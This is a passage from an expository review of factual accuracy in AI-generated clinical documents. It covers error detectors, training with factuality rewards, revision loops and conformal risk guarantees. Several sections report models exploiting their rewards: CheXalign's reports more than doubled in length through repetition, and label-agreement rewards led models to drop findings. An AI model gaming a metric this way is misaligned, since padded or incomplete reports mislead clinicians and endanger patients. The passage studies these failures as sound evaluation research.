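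In one example, "severe acute pulmonary edema" becomes "no pulmonary edema", and the height of a breathing tube's tip above the point where the windpipe divides changes from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm. The altered report's impression still gives the height as 4.3 cm, so a checker could detect the contradiction without using the image. But a model that gets the tube's position wrong may well repeat the same wrong distance in both places.

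*MedAutoCorrect* (Asiimwe, Surís and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on 120,123 altered reports. The detector uses the X-ray to label each word in a report as correct or wrong. On planted errors, it found 88% of the wrong words, but only 49% of the words it flagged were wrong. Some of the planted errors were absurd, such as "abdominal size is normal" in place of "heart size is normal" in a chest X-ray report.

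The team then applied the detector, together with a program that rewrites flagged words, to real drafts. For a deliberately weak system that retrieves old reports, label F1 rose from 0.183 to 0.330. For the stronger region-guided model of Tanida and colleagues, the paper reports a rise from 0.447 to 0.463, but these two figures use different averages. When both are computed from overall precision and recall, the score falls from 0.468 to 0.463.

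In one example, the draft called the lungs "well expanded and clear", although the radiologist had described a consolidation at the base of the left lung. The system replaced "expanded" with "aerated" but did not detect that "clear" was wrong.

Planted errors differ from those a model makes itself. Neither *ReXErr* nor *MedAutoCorrect* plants omissions. Rao and colleagues also choose errors about rarely mentioned details more often, which gives variety but not a realistic mix. Severity is also hard to plan. Every error planted in RadMatch's CT reports was meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. Small changes were harder to catch in the study of cancer papers, where the models accepted subtly altered facts more often than contradictory ones.

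A model's own errors are also sentences to which the model assigned a high probability. A judge with similar training may assign them a high probability too. In VeriFact's test, the same Llama model wrote and judged the summaries, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

Planted errors can still be useful for training. In *ReFINE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a metric on reports to which GPT-4 had added different numbers of errors. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75, compared with 0.64 for GREEN. But before a hospital relies on a checker, clinicians should test it on unaltered drafts from the system it will monitor, searching the notes for omissions as well as checking the statements it flags.

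## Reducing errors by training and by revising drafts

Labelers and checkers can help reduce errors as well as grade finished drafts. During training, their scores can steer a model away from false statements. After training, they can mark passages for the model to rewrite. In both cases, the model may produce text that satisfies the checker but doesn't describe the patient accurately, or it may avoid errors by leaving out information.

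### Rewarding agreement between labels

Unlike the usual next-word training, reinforcement learning scores the whole draft. The model samples a draft word by word, and a program gives the draft a reward r, such as its agreement with the reference. Training then minimizes

−(r − b) · log p(draft | source),

where b is a baseline, often the reward for the draft that the model writes when it always picks the most probable word. If the sampled draft earns 0.8 and the baseline is 0.6, training makes the sampled words more probable. If the draft earns 0.4, training makes them less probable. Any program that outputs a score can supply r, even a labeler made of hand-written rules.

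Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, used the rule-based CheXpert labeler to score drafts against reference reports. For each category, a draft earns 1 if its label matches the reference's, 0 if it does not, and 0.5 if either text is uncertain. A finding that the draft doesn't mention counts as negative.

On the Boston images, a model rewarded only for word overlap agreed with the reference on 83.4% of labels. Rewarding only label agreement raised this to 86.8%, but a program that marked every finding as negative would have reached 82.8%, only 4 points lower. Precision rose from 0.419 to 0.634, but recall fell from 0.360 to 0.227, and the F1 calculated from these figures fell from 0.39 to 0.33. For every 100 positive findings in the references, the model made 13 false reports instead of 50, but it found only 23 of the 100 instead of 36.

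The form of the reward explains the lower recall. Suppose a finding is present with probability p. Reporting it earns p on average and leaving it out earns 1 − p, so reporting it earns more only if p is above 0.5. For a model with an F1 of 0.4, the cut-off that maximizes F1 would be about 0.2. Most findings are absent from most patients, so leaving a finding out usually earns more. The version trained on both rewards had a precision of zero for edema, consolidation, fractures and lung lesions, mostly because it never reported them. Liu and colleagues also attribute the poor recall to the reward.

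### The same reward for summaries of text

Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, applied a similar reward to a model that writes the impression from the findings. They trained it on reports from Stanford and Rhode Island Hospital, with label agreement, ROUGE or both as the reward. All versions also kept the ordinary next-word loss, because models trained on a reward alone tend to produce text that is hard to read.

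| Reward | Label F1, Stanford | Label F1, Rhode Island | ROUGE-L, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.559 | 0.693 | 0.466 |
| ROUGE | 0.632 | 0.733 | 0.495 |
| Label agreement | 0.659 | 0.754 | 0.480 |
| Both | 0.645 | 0.748 | 0.493 |

Label F1 rose this time, although the reward again counted agreement on absent findings. The difference may arise because the source is a findings section, which names the diseases the radiologist saw. The model's probabilities are therefore probably close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little.

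Most of the gain at Stanford also came from the ROUGE reward, which contains no medical knowledge. Without any reward, the model wrote the safe phrase "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries on the validation set, while radiologists used it in 17%. With both rewards, the model's share fell to 24%. A summary that names the actual findings scores better on both ROUGE and labels.

The CheXpert labeler both rewarded and scored these summaries, so the label F1 alone would be weak evidence. But two radiologists also ranked summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing their source. They considered the model with both rewards more correct than the unrewarded model in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. They considered it more correct than the original radiologists' impressions in 23% of comparisons and less correct in 28%. However, they ranked it less fluent than the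 unrewarded model in 33% of comparisons and more fluent in 7%.

### Rewarding entities and relations

A fixed list of categories leaves out most of a report's vocabulary. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* therefore rewarded overlap between the medical terms in the draft and those in the reference, measured by F1. But this reward still counts "pleural" and "effusion" as matches if the reference rules out a left pleural effusion and the draft describes a large one. A second version added an entailment model, which cancels the match if the draft's sentence contradicts the closest sentence in the reference.

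The paper combined both versions with a reward for BERTScore. The table converts its precision and recall for five common findings on Boston images into counts per 100 positive findings in the references.

| Training | Found | Falsely reported | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 41 | 43 | 0.447 |
| With BERTScore reward | 68 | 78 | 0.549 |
| With BERTScore and term reward | 73 | 85 | 0.567 |
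| With BERTScore, term and entailment reward | 65 | 64 | 0.567 |

These rewards had the opposite effect to label agreement. The models reported far more disease, and the term reward doubled the number of false reports. The entailment model removed about a quarter of these false reports but also some true findings, so F1 did not change. Which of the last two models is better depends on whether missed or false findings do more harm, which F1 does not measure.

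The entailment model was only 78% accurate on pairs of radiology sentences. In one example, the reference stated that mild edema could not be excluded, but the draft reported mild edema. Two radiologists preferred the paper's drafts in 36.5% of cases and those of R2Gen, an older generator, in 12%. This comparison provides no direct evidence for the factual rewards, because the radiologists judged only the version with the BERTScore reward and the two systems also had different architectures.

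Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, built the negation check into the terms themselves. They compared three rewards based on RadGraph entities, which include a status such as present or absent:

- The simplest counts an entity as correct if its words and its status match the reference.
- The middle one also requires that the entity is linked to something in both texts, or in neither.
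- The strictest requires the same link to the same entity.

Label F1 for the five findings was 0.448 without a reward. It rose to 0.594 with the simplest reward, 0.622 with the middle one and 0.514 with the strictest. On reports from Indiana, which the model had not seen in training, the middle reward raised label F1 from 0.331 to 0.491. This is better evidence than in the 2019 study of X-ray reports because CheXbert computed the label F1 and a different program supplied the reward, although both programs relied on the same references.

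The middle reward doesn't measure whether each finding is matched to the correct body part. A draft with a rib lesion and a clavicle fracture would get the full score against a reference with a rib fracture and a clavicle lesion, because the same words occur and each is linked to something. The strictest reward would give the swapped draft a lower score. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that it performed worse because it is too restrictive. A model that rarely gets credit for nearly correct descriptions has little guidance on how to improve.

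### Longer reports and higher scores

Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) documented in *CheXalign* how a model can exploit a reward. As mentioned earlier, the generated reports became much longer when GREEN supplied the reward.

Their method needs no reinforcement learning. An existing report generator, CheXagent, wrote four drafts for each of 80,000 sets of X-rays. GREEN compared the drafts with the radiologist's report, and the best and worst draft became a preference pair. The team then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

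−log σ( β · [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] ).

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives to a draft, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better draft gains probability relative to the worse one.

The better drafts were on average only 6.9% longer than the worse ones, but after training the average report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words. The radiologists' own reports averaged 58.4 words. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements, either verbatim or paraphrased.

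GREEN's formula suggests why repeating correct statements might raise the score. A draft with two matching findings and one significant error scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the draft makes both correct statements twice and the judge model counts each repetition as a match, the score rises to 4/5, or 0.80, even though the patient's doctor learns nothing more.

Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled score, which divides GREEN by the ratio of the draft's length to the reference's length when the draft is longer. A draft that has a GREEN score of 0.8 and is twice as long as the reference gets 0.4. They used this score to choose among trained versions of the model, and reports from the chosen DPO version averaged 68.7 words. They did not use it to select the preference pairs, so the training data still favored longer reports.

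With these settings, GREEN rose from 0.249 to 0.325 and macro-averaged label F1 from 0.389 to 0.415. Choosing the pairs with BERTScore, a general measure of similarity, raised GREEN less, to 0.285, but label F1 more, to 0.425. Label F1 may have risen less with GREEN-chosen pairs because the model had over-optimized GREEN. For the stronger generator CheXagent-2, training on pairs chosen with GREEN raised GREEN by 19% but macro label F1 by only 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

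A radiologist examined drafts for only three cases. In one of them, the trained CheXagent-2 reported small effusions that the untrained version had missed. The trained version also described the heart as "enlarged but stable", although it had no earlier image for comparison.

A reward can also make reports too short, as in the earlier experiment that rewarded only RadGraph F1. A reported gain is more convincing if it appears in a measure not used in training and if the paper also gives report lengths, precision and recall.

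### References that teach a model to add facts

All these rewards treat the human-written reference as correct and complete. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested the effect of references that the source does not support. They studied discharge instructions, the plain-language summaries that patients take home, and used the hospital course written for other clinicians as the source.

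Two medical students in their final clinical years compared 100 doctor-written summaries with these hospital courses. They found 286 unsupported or contradicted items, including 52 conditions, 34 details about medications and 35 about times. Only 15 contradicted the source. Most of the others were probably true, since the doctors knew the patients and had the complete chart. After discussion, the students agreed on an average of 2.86 items per summary, but both had independently marked only 1.55 of them.

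When doctor-written summaries include details missing from the hospital course, they train a model that sees only the hospital course to add unsupported facts. Suppose that half of these summaries tell patients to return in two weeks, and the hospital course doesn't indicate which patients. The next-word loss is lowest when the model gives this sentence a probability of 50% for every patient. The model then invents appointments as often as doctors mention real ones. A reward based on agreement with the reference has a similar flaw, because it gives credit for unsupported statements that happen to match.

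Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the 286 items by hand. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, once on the original 100 summaries and once on the cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples, or none. The students then checked summaries for 20 new hospital stays without knowing which model had written them, and also counted missing key facts.

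| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Training on cleaned summaries reduced Llama 2's hallucinations by 40% without increasing its omissions. In one example, the source mentioned that a patient took metformin. The model trained on the original summaries wrote that she should increase the dose to 1,000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on cleaned summaries wrote that she should continue her medications as before. Both outputs wrongly included an instruction to keep taking antibiotics at home.

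Unsupported medication details fell from nine to one across the 20 summaries, and unsupported conditions from 16 to seven. Contradictions rose from three to four, which is unsurprising because the references contained few contradictions to remove. The overall effect is plausible but uncertain. The counts varied so much between patients that the difference of 1.05 is only about 1.5 times its standard error, if we treat the two sets of summaries as independent samples.

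GPT-4 made fewer errors and left out less with no examples than with the original ones. A strong model that imitates local documents may therefore copy their gaps as well as their style. Cleaning the examples is also slow. Each student spent 36 hours labeling and discussing the 100 doctor-written summaries, and a hospital would have to repeat the work for each kind of document.

### Correcting a draft or cutting it

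In revision, a detector marks suspicious passages in a finished draft, and a language model rewrites them using the source. In the false draft about the 66-year-old woman, a perfect detector would mark five of the seven claims. If the model deleted them, only the claims that she has pneumonia and diabetes would remain. The draft would contain no hallucinations, but the next doctor would not learn that her metformin dose had doubled or that her cancer treatment had ended. A good revision replaces the old dose with the new one.

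Counting hallucinations rewards both kinds of revision equally. An evaluation that counts nothing else can therefore mistake a shorter summary for a better one.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by instructing the model to correct or remove unsupported passages, keep marked passages that turn out to be accurate, and add important facts that the draft lacks. The detector then checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the cycle reaches a fixed limit.

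The team tested two detectors. The first was MedCAT, which Searle and colleagues used to find medical terms. Here it marks concepts that don't occur in the source. The second was a language model prompted with the annotation rules from Hegselmann and colleagues.

Revising every summary takes several runs of the model, so Seethakantha and colleagues also used the drafts and revisions for training. A first draft and its revision form a preference pair, with the revision as the better text. They trained the model on many such pairs with DPO. The trained model writes its summary in a single pass.

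The tests used the same task and annotation rules as Hegselmann and colleagues, with cases from their set of 20 hospital stays. Two clinicians marked errors without knowing which method had produced each summary, and settled their disagreements. They also rated how well each summary covered the relevant content. All rows except the last are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions | Relevance (1 to 5) |
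|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 22 | 5 | 3.95 |
| Preference training on MedCAT revisions | 15 | 8 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 36 | – | 4.08 |

Preference training left 15 hallucinations, 48% fewer than the untuned model produced and 74% fewer than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the untuned model's errors, as one would expect, since those summaries contain many unsupported facts. It also raised the fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53, despite the added errors.

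Clinicians counted the errors, so the gain can't come from a detector scoring its own corrections. But the entire improvement over the untuned model came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at eight and now made up more than half of the errors. MedCAT compares terms, so it doesn't flag a wrong dose of the right drug. This can't fully explain the remaining contradictions, because revision with the same detector left only one. Chance may also have contributed, since the counts are small.

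The clinicians did not count omissions. The relevance ratings are somewhat reassuring, since preference training raised them from 3.23 to 3.90. However, revision without a detector reached 4.20, and the rating fell step by step as the number of hallucinations fell. The instruction to add missing facts probably made the summaries more complete, while the detectors' marks led the model to cut some relevant content along with the errors. The differences are small, but they fit the concern that deleting doubtful claims creates omissions.

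The ranking of models is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 produced more hallucinations than the untuned Llama but covered the relevant content much better, and a summary with more statements has more chances to be wrong. A single clinician found only 15 hallucinations in summaries from Gemma 3, a model half Llama's size, before any training and 13 afterwards. Choosing a different model could therefore reduce hallucinations as much as the whole procedure. The main results include only the best detector for each method. If the team picked it by its result on the same test cases, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

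### Why a weak detector can still help

Hegselmann and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on their 100 generated summaries. Only 3.4% of the passages MedCAT marked corresponded to real errors, and it found 20% of the errors. For GPT-4, the figures were 13% and 22%.

It is surprising that such marks help. The likely reason is that the rewriting model receives the marked passage together with the source and can keep the passage if the source supports it. The marks direct its attention to certain passages, and even poor marks seem to work better than a general request to check the draft. But a false alarm can lead the model to weaken or delete a true statement, and errors that the detector misses can enter the training pairs as part of the "better" text.

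### Preference pairs from synthetic edits

Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, replaced the detector with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they told to edit summaries as a clinical expert would. The GPT models either added errors to a doctor-written summary, making the original the better summary in the pair, or improved a small model's summary, making the edited version the better one.

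Training on these pairs raised an automatic factuality score by 1.35% to 2.04% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and by 2.93% to 4.64% for the older GPT-2. Human evaluators preferred the best model's summaries for factuality 78% of the time.

GPT-4's edits were less expert than intended. A doctor and two medical students reviewed a sample of ten cases. When GPT-4 was supposed to make a summary more factual, about 52% of its additions did so, but only 12% of its deletions did. Nearly half of its edits in this direction were deletions. Many pairs therefore trained the model to prefer a text from which something had been removed for no factual reason. The first direction treats doctor-written summaries as the better text, so it also rewards any unsupported facts they contain.

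### A revision loop that works from a shortened source

Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, divided the work into steps that need no training:

1. The system keeps a fixed share of the source's sentences.
2. A language model drafts a summary from them.
3. A detector marks a sentence if a language model finds no support for it in the full source, or if the drafting model paid little attention to the source while writing it.
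4. The language model rewrites the marked sentences.
5. A control program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no new problems appear, the attention scores settle or the loop reaches its limit.

On Boston hospital records, a judge model rated the severity of hallucinations at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.11 for summaries by Llama 3.2 without these steps. The completeness rating was 3.43, compared with 3.25. One language model helped guide the revision and another with a similar task scored it, so both may miss the same errors.

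The paper also reports a survey in which 23 people compared drafts with their revisions. Between 78% and 91% recognized the draft as the one with more hallucinations. But the survey covered just three notes. At least ten participants held a master's degree, but the paper reports no medical qualification for them. Because all three drafts were known to contain hallucinations, the survey shows that the system can repair a bad draft but doesn't measure how often it makes a good draft worse.

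Omissions are a particular risk in this design. The detector checks the draft against the full source, but the rewriting step receives only the sentences kept at the start. If the first step drops the progress note with the woman's new metformin dose, the detector can mark "500 mg" as wrong, but the rewriting model has no way to find the right number, so it can only delete the dose or guess.

The published formula for choosing sentences adds to this concern. It averages the attention weights from each word in a sentence to the words of that sentence. In a standard language model, each word's weights add up to 1, so the formula gives every sentence the same score and cannot rank them. The software presumably does something else, but the paper doesn't explain how the software selects facts to drop. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system does not address subtle omissions.

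## What can be guaranteed statistically

Better training and revision reduce errors, but neither gives a hospital an upper limit on how many remain. Statistical methods can set such a limit, though only for certain kinds of error and only on average.

### How small error rates add up

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, write hospital courses from Boston records. About 6.1% of the sentences had no support in the source, and the summaries averaged 17 sentences. If every sentence had the same chance of being unsupported, and errors were independent, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence would be

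1 − (1 − 0.061)¹⁷ = 0.66.

The same calculation gives about 29% for five-sentence radiology impressions, where 6.6% of sentences are unsupported, and 96% for 36-sentence discharge summaries, where 8.5% are unsupported. Lowering the share to 5% for 17-sentence summaries would require reducing the rate of unsupported sentences from 6.1% to 0.3%.

Real errors cluster, so the true shares of faulty summaries are lower. At a rate of 6.1%, summaries average about one unsupported sentence each. If every faulty summary contained three, only 35% of summaries would be faulty.

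Theorems showing that language models must hallucinate mostly concern facts that a model has to recall from its training data. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other data, so if it appears in the training data once or never, a model that answers with a plausible date will often be wrong. A clinical summary's facts are in the source notes, so a program that only copied sentences from those notes would never add an unsupported statement, although its selection could still mislead. Reports written from images are a partial exception, because an X-ray may not contain enough information to settle a diagnosis.

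Faithful summaries are therefore possible in principle, but no one can prove that a particular language model will always write them. Researchers can, however, limit how often an error gets past a checker.

### How CARE sets a threshold for unsupported sentences

Conformal risk control chooses a checker's threshold from labeled examples so that the expected error on new, similar cases stays below a chosen level, α. CARE applies it to finished drafts in four steps:

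1. GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of calibration summaries as supported or unsupported. These labels define what counts as a hallucination.
2. A cheaper judge model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The average is the sentence's support score.
3. CARE flags every sentence whose score is at or below a threshold. A summary counts as a failure if it contains at least one hallucination that CARE has not flagged.
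4. The system picks the lowest threshold, and so the fewest flags, that satisfies the rule below.

n/(n+1) × observed risk + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration documents, and the observed risk is the share of those documents that are failures. For new summaries, the method requires only the judge's scores and the threshold.

In four of the five datasets, n was 350, and the main results use α = 0.15. If k calibration documents contain an unflagged hallucination, the rule requires (k + 1)/351 ≤ 0.15, so k can be at most 51. That is 14.6% of the calibration documents, rather than 15%.

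The extra 1 stands for the new document. If we knew whether CARE would fail on that document at each threshold, we could choose the lowest threshold at which at most 15% of all 351 documents were failures. If the new document comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its chance of being a failure is at most 15%. In practice we don't know its outcome, so we count it as a failure. This can only raise the threshold and add flags, which cannot cause CARE to miss a hallucination.

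The rule also sets a minimum number of calibration documents. Even with no failures, α = 0.15 requires at least 6 documents, and α = 0.01 requires at least 99. Bedi and colleagues describe 0.15 as a moderate target, not as a clinical recommendation.

One of the paper's examples is a visit note for a 58-year-old man with heart failure who became short of breath while playing tennis. With a threshold of 0.70, CARE flagged 6 of the draft's 33 sentences. Two were hallucinations according to GPT-5, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes. The other four were false alarms, including an instruction to schedule a follow-up appointment, which the judge model had scored 0 but GPT-5 had labeled supported.

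### Two thresholds for omissions

CARE treats a source sentence as an omission if it is important and the summary does not cover it. GPT-5 labels both properties in the calibration documents, using a human-written reference summary as a guide to importance. The judge gives each source sentence one score for importance and another for how completely the summary leaves it out. If both scores reach their thresholds, CARE shows the sentence to the reviewer as a possible omission.

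The risk to limit is the share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to surface, averaged over documents. A document counts as 0.05 if CARE misses one of its 20 omissions, and as 0 if it has no omissions.

With two thresholds, calibrating one and then adding the other as a filter isn't enough, because the filter removes some omissions already surfaced. When Bedi and colleagues tried this with a target of 15%, the average share of missed omissions was between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

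They therefore test 441 pairs of thresholds, with 21 possible values for each threshold. Before looking at any results, they order the pairs roughly from those that show the reviewer the most text to those that show the least. They then test each pair in turn, checking whether the calibration data rule out, at the 5% level, a true risk above 15%. They stop at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that shows the reviewer the fewest sentences.

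Stopping at the first failure limits the chance of accepting a pair whose risk is above 15%. If the procedure tested all 441 pairs separately, some of these could easily pass by chance. In a fixed sequence, it can accept one only if the first such pair in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The chosen pair therefore keeps the average share of missed omissions at or below 15% with 95% confidence.

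The guarantee for hallucinations is weaker in this respect because it holds only on average over the calibration sets a hospital might draw. An unlucky set can leave the true risk above 15%.

The procedure for omissions needs at least 19 calibration documents. If CARE misses no omissions in any of n documents, the p-value is 0.85ⁿ, the smallest possible, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 19. With fewer documents, CARE shows the reviewer the entire source, which satisfies the guarantee but saves no work. More calibration documents reduce the workload. For hospital courses, CARE surfaced an average of 99 out of about 115 sentences with 25 calibration documents, and 79 with 100.

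### Results and review workload

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of summary, all written by Llama-3.3-70B. They randomly split each dataset into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results. The target for both risks was 15%.

| Summary | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences surfaced |
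|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes from conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% (15 of 52) |
| Hospital courses | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% (71 of 115) |
| Radiology impressions | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% (2 of 8) |
| Discharge summaries from many notes | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% (236 of 359) |
| Abstracts of research articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% (122 of 169) |

All the averages met the target. For hallucinations, the workload is manageable, since a reviewer of a 17-sentence hospital course has to check two or three flagged sentences. A method that controls the same risk by rejecting whole summaries would have discarded 28% to 84% of them, depending on the dataset and scoring rule.

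The guarantee is much less useful for omissions in long documents, because a reviewer still has to read 62% to 72% of the source. Most of the text surfaced for review is not an omission. In a sample of 16 hospital courses, two clinicians each marked only about 15% of the source sentences as important and missing. In the discharge dataset, about 19% of the surfaced sentences repeated something already surfaced for the same patient, because staff had copied text from note to note.

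Even this much reading doesn't make a long summary complete. CARE missed at least one omission in 56% of the research articles, 63% of the hospital courses and 94% of the discharge summaries. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits the average share of omissions missed, not the number of documents with a missed omission.

The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but people must then check more text. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, CARE caught every hallucination by flagging every sentence. The entailment model that Bedi and colleagues tested had to flag 40% to 74% of summary sentences. A "risk-controlled" system can therefore be useless in practice, and its guaranteed error rate means little without the share of text that a person must check.

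Leaving the threshold at a default of 0.5 was not reliable either. In five of the seven combinations of checker and dataset that the team tested this way, 15.8% to 19.6% of summaries contained an unflagged hallucination. The share of sentences flagged also depended on which model wrote the text. After recalibration, CARE flagged 37% to 62% of the sentences in visit notes and hospital courses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, compared with about 14% for Llama. Bedi and colleagues suggest this is because the judge rated more of the Gemini and GPT sentences as only partly supported.

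### How the calibration labels compare with clinicians' labels

GPT-5's labels define the errors that CARE controls, so the guarantee is only as meaningful as those labels. To test the labels, two clinicians independently labeled 46 documents. Bedi and colleagues used F1 to measure agreement on individual error sentences.

| Label | GPT-5 and clinicians | The two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions in hospital courses | 0.80 | 0.85 |
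| Omissions in visit notes | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations in hospital courses | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hallucinations in visit notes | 0.56 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians on omissions nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It was clearly more lenient about hallucinations in visit notes, where it found only 48% of the sentences the clinicians had marked.

With thresholds set using GPT-5's labels, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations that the clinicians marked (88%, counting each clinician's marks separately). But in the visit notes, 20% of documents contained an unflagged hallucination according to one clinician and 27% according to the other, both above the 15% target. The average share of missed omissions in these notes was 7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's. These figures come from only 15 documents, so one or two cases make a large difference, but they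 still show that a system's error rate can be above the target when doctors label the errors, even if it meets the target using a model's labels.

The labeler and the judge also come from the same family of models and may overlook the same errors. Of the 19 hallucinations in visit notes that clinicians marked and GPT-5 missed, 7 had received a perfect support score from GPT-5-mini. To estimate the possible effect of such shared errors, the team took hallucinations that the judge had rated as supported, relabeled them as if GPT-5 had missed them too, and recalibrated the system. In the discharge dataset, the share of summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%. A hospital can avoid this problem by calibrating with clinicians' labels, but the labeling takes clinicians' time.

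### The 75-review study

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 visit notes or hospital courses. Whether they saw CARE's marks was randomized for each document. They highlighted important source content that was missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

| Measure | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or surfaced by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
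| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician did not highlight it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Only 17.7% of the source sentences that CARE surfaced were omissions by GPT-5's labels, but highlights by clinicians without CARE were no more precise, at 15.2%.

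So far, there is evidence that CARE brings more omissions to reviewers' attention in the same time, but not that the final summaries are better. According to an automatic check by GPT-5, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. Clinicians corrected flagged hallucinations about as often as unflagged ones (51% and 58%). The study used an earlier version of the system, so its results don't apply directly to the thresholds in the other experiments.

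### Earlier conformal methods

CARE leaves the draft intact and marks parts of it. Earlier methods changed what the user receives.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gives the user several drafts, with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable in a chosen share of cases. For a chest X-ray, the system samples reports one at a time, discards any that are too improbable or too similar to an earlier one, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The researchers calibrate all three thresholds on labeled examples.

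If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven drafts would include at least one acceptable draft with probability 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 92%. In practice, drafts from the same model tend to repeat errors, so the system may need more than seven. It stops after 20, and if the model rarely produces an acceptable report in 20 attempts, no threshold can meet a strict target.

A radiologist would still have to find the acceptable draft in the set, which requires reading the image. The paper also offers a guarantee for single sentences, but its test of correctness is weak. A sentence passes if its ROUGE-L score against any sentence in the reference is at least 0.4. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "There is no pleural effusion" scores 0.8 against "There is a pleural effusion", so the first sentence would pass even when the patient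 has an effusion.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer with its least certain claims deleted. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, and the system scores each one, for instance by how many of five alternative answers also contain it. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are correct. With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80% fully correct answers, it uses the 40th smallest of these cut-offs for new answers.

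The method was tested on general questions and mathematics problems, not on clinical text. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but only about half of the claims remained. The guarantee doesn't limit omissions, so even an empty answer would satisfy it. In a discharge summary, the method would turn possible hallucinations into omissions.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select whole reports that a hospital can use as they are and leave the others to experts. The guarantee limits the expected share of unacceptable reports among those selected. A small model first predicts from several features, such as how similar repeated drafts for the same X-ray are, whether a report is acceptable. Each new report then gets a p-value:

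p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration reports with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 199 calibration reports, and three unacceptable ones score at least as high as the new report. The new report's p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. With 100 new reports and a limit of 10%, the method selects this report if at least 20 of the 100 have p-values of 0.02 or less. Even if all 100 were unacceptable, only about two would be expected to have p-values that low, which is 10% of 20.

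The guarantee is mathematically sound, but its meaning depends on how "acceptable" is defined. Gui and colleagues count a chest X-ray report as acceptable if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels match the reference, with each label reduced to positive or not positive. As with label F1, a draft that gets the size, side and course of a pleural effusion wrong can still pass, because those errors don't change any of the 14 labels.

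Allowing two mismatches permits an even worse error. If a patient's only finding is a pneumothorax and the draft describes a normal chest, the two texts differ on just two labels, "pneumothorax" and "no finding", so the draft still counts as acceptable. Quach and colleagues use a stricter rule, a match on all 14 labels, which would reject this draft but not the one with the wrong effusion.

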